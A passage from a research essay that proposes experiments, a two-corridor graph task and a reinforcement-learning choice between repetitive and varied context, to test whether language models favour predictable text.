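| Repetition removed, fact supplied | Loops much less | Keeps returning to loops |

The last row distinguishes the accounts best, but a single hint may not be enough because the model could loop at another hard step in the problem. Researchers would need traces in which the teacher's solution can supply every hard step.

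### A choice between two equal paths

A more direct test would offer a model two paths that differ only in how predictable they are. In a new version of the graph task, the walk would enter one of two corridors at the root, each with probability 0.5. Both would lead to the goal in 20 steps. One corridor would have a single route. In the other, the walk would move at random to one of eight nodes at each step, adding 3 bits of surprise per step, or 60 bits in total. The list of connections would show which corridor is which, and the labels would change in every example so that the network couldn't just favour one label.

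A network that learns the training probabilities should give each corridor 0.5. One that prefers predictable text should favour the single route, and if it values long-run accuracy, it should favour that route more strongly as the corridors get longer. Testing one trained network wouldn't be enough, because networks can learn the probabilities imperfectly. In the task with five equally likely spokes, Pipis and colleagues describe errors of around 0.05 on probabilities that should all have been 0.2. If researchers trained 20 networks that had no preference, 15 or more would lean towards the single route only about 2% of the time.

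A consistent lean toward the single route could still come from a learning error, since that route is easier to learn and small networks may give easy options too much probability. Repeating the test with larger, better-trained networks would help check this, because a learning error should shrink in them.

The same idea could work with a model trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model would choose between two codes, and the program would then add repetitive text to the context for one code and varied text for the other. Both choices would earn the same reward. The program should write the text because models make fewer mistakes in repetitive text, so a model that wrote its own could earn more by choosing repetition. The codes should change every round so that the model can't copy its previous choice, and the program should make the first few choices so that the model sees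 both outcomes equally often.

No published study appears to have run any of these tests. The closest is the task with five equally likely spokes, where the network favoured some spokes over others. All five were equally predictable, so its choices don't show whether it prefers predictable text.
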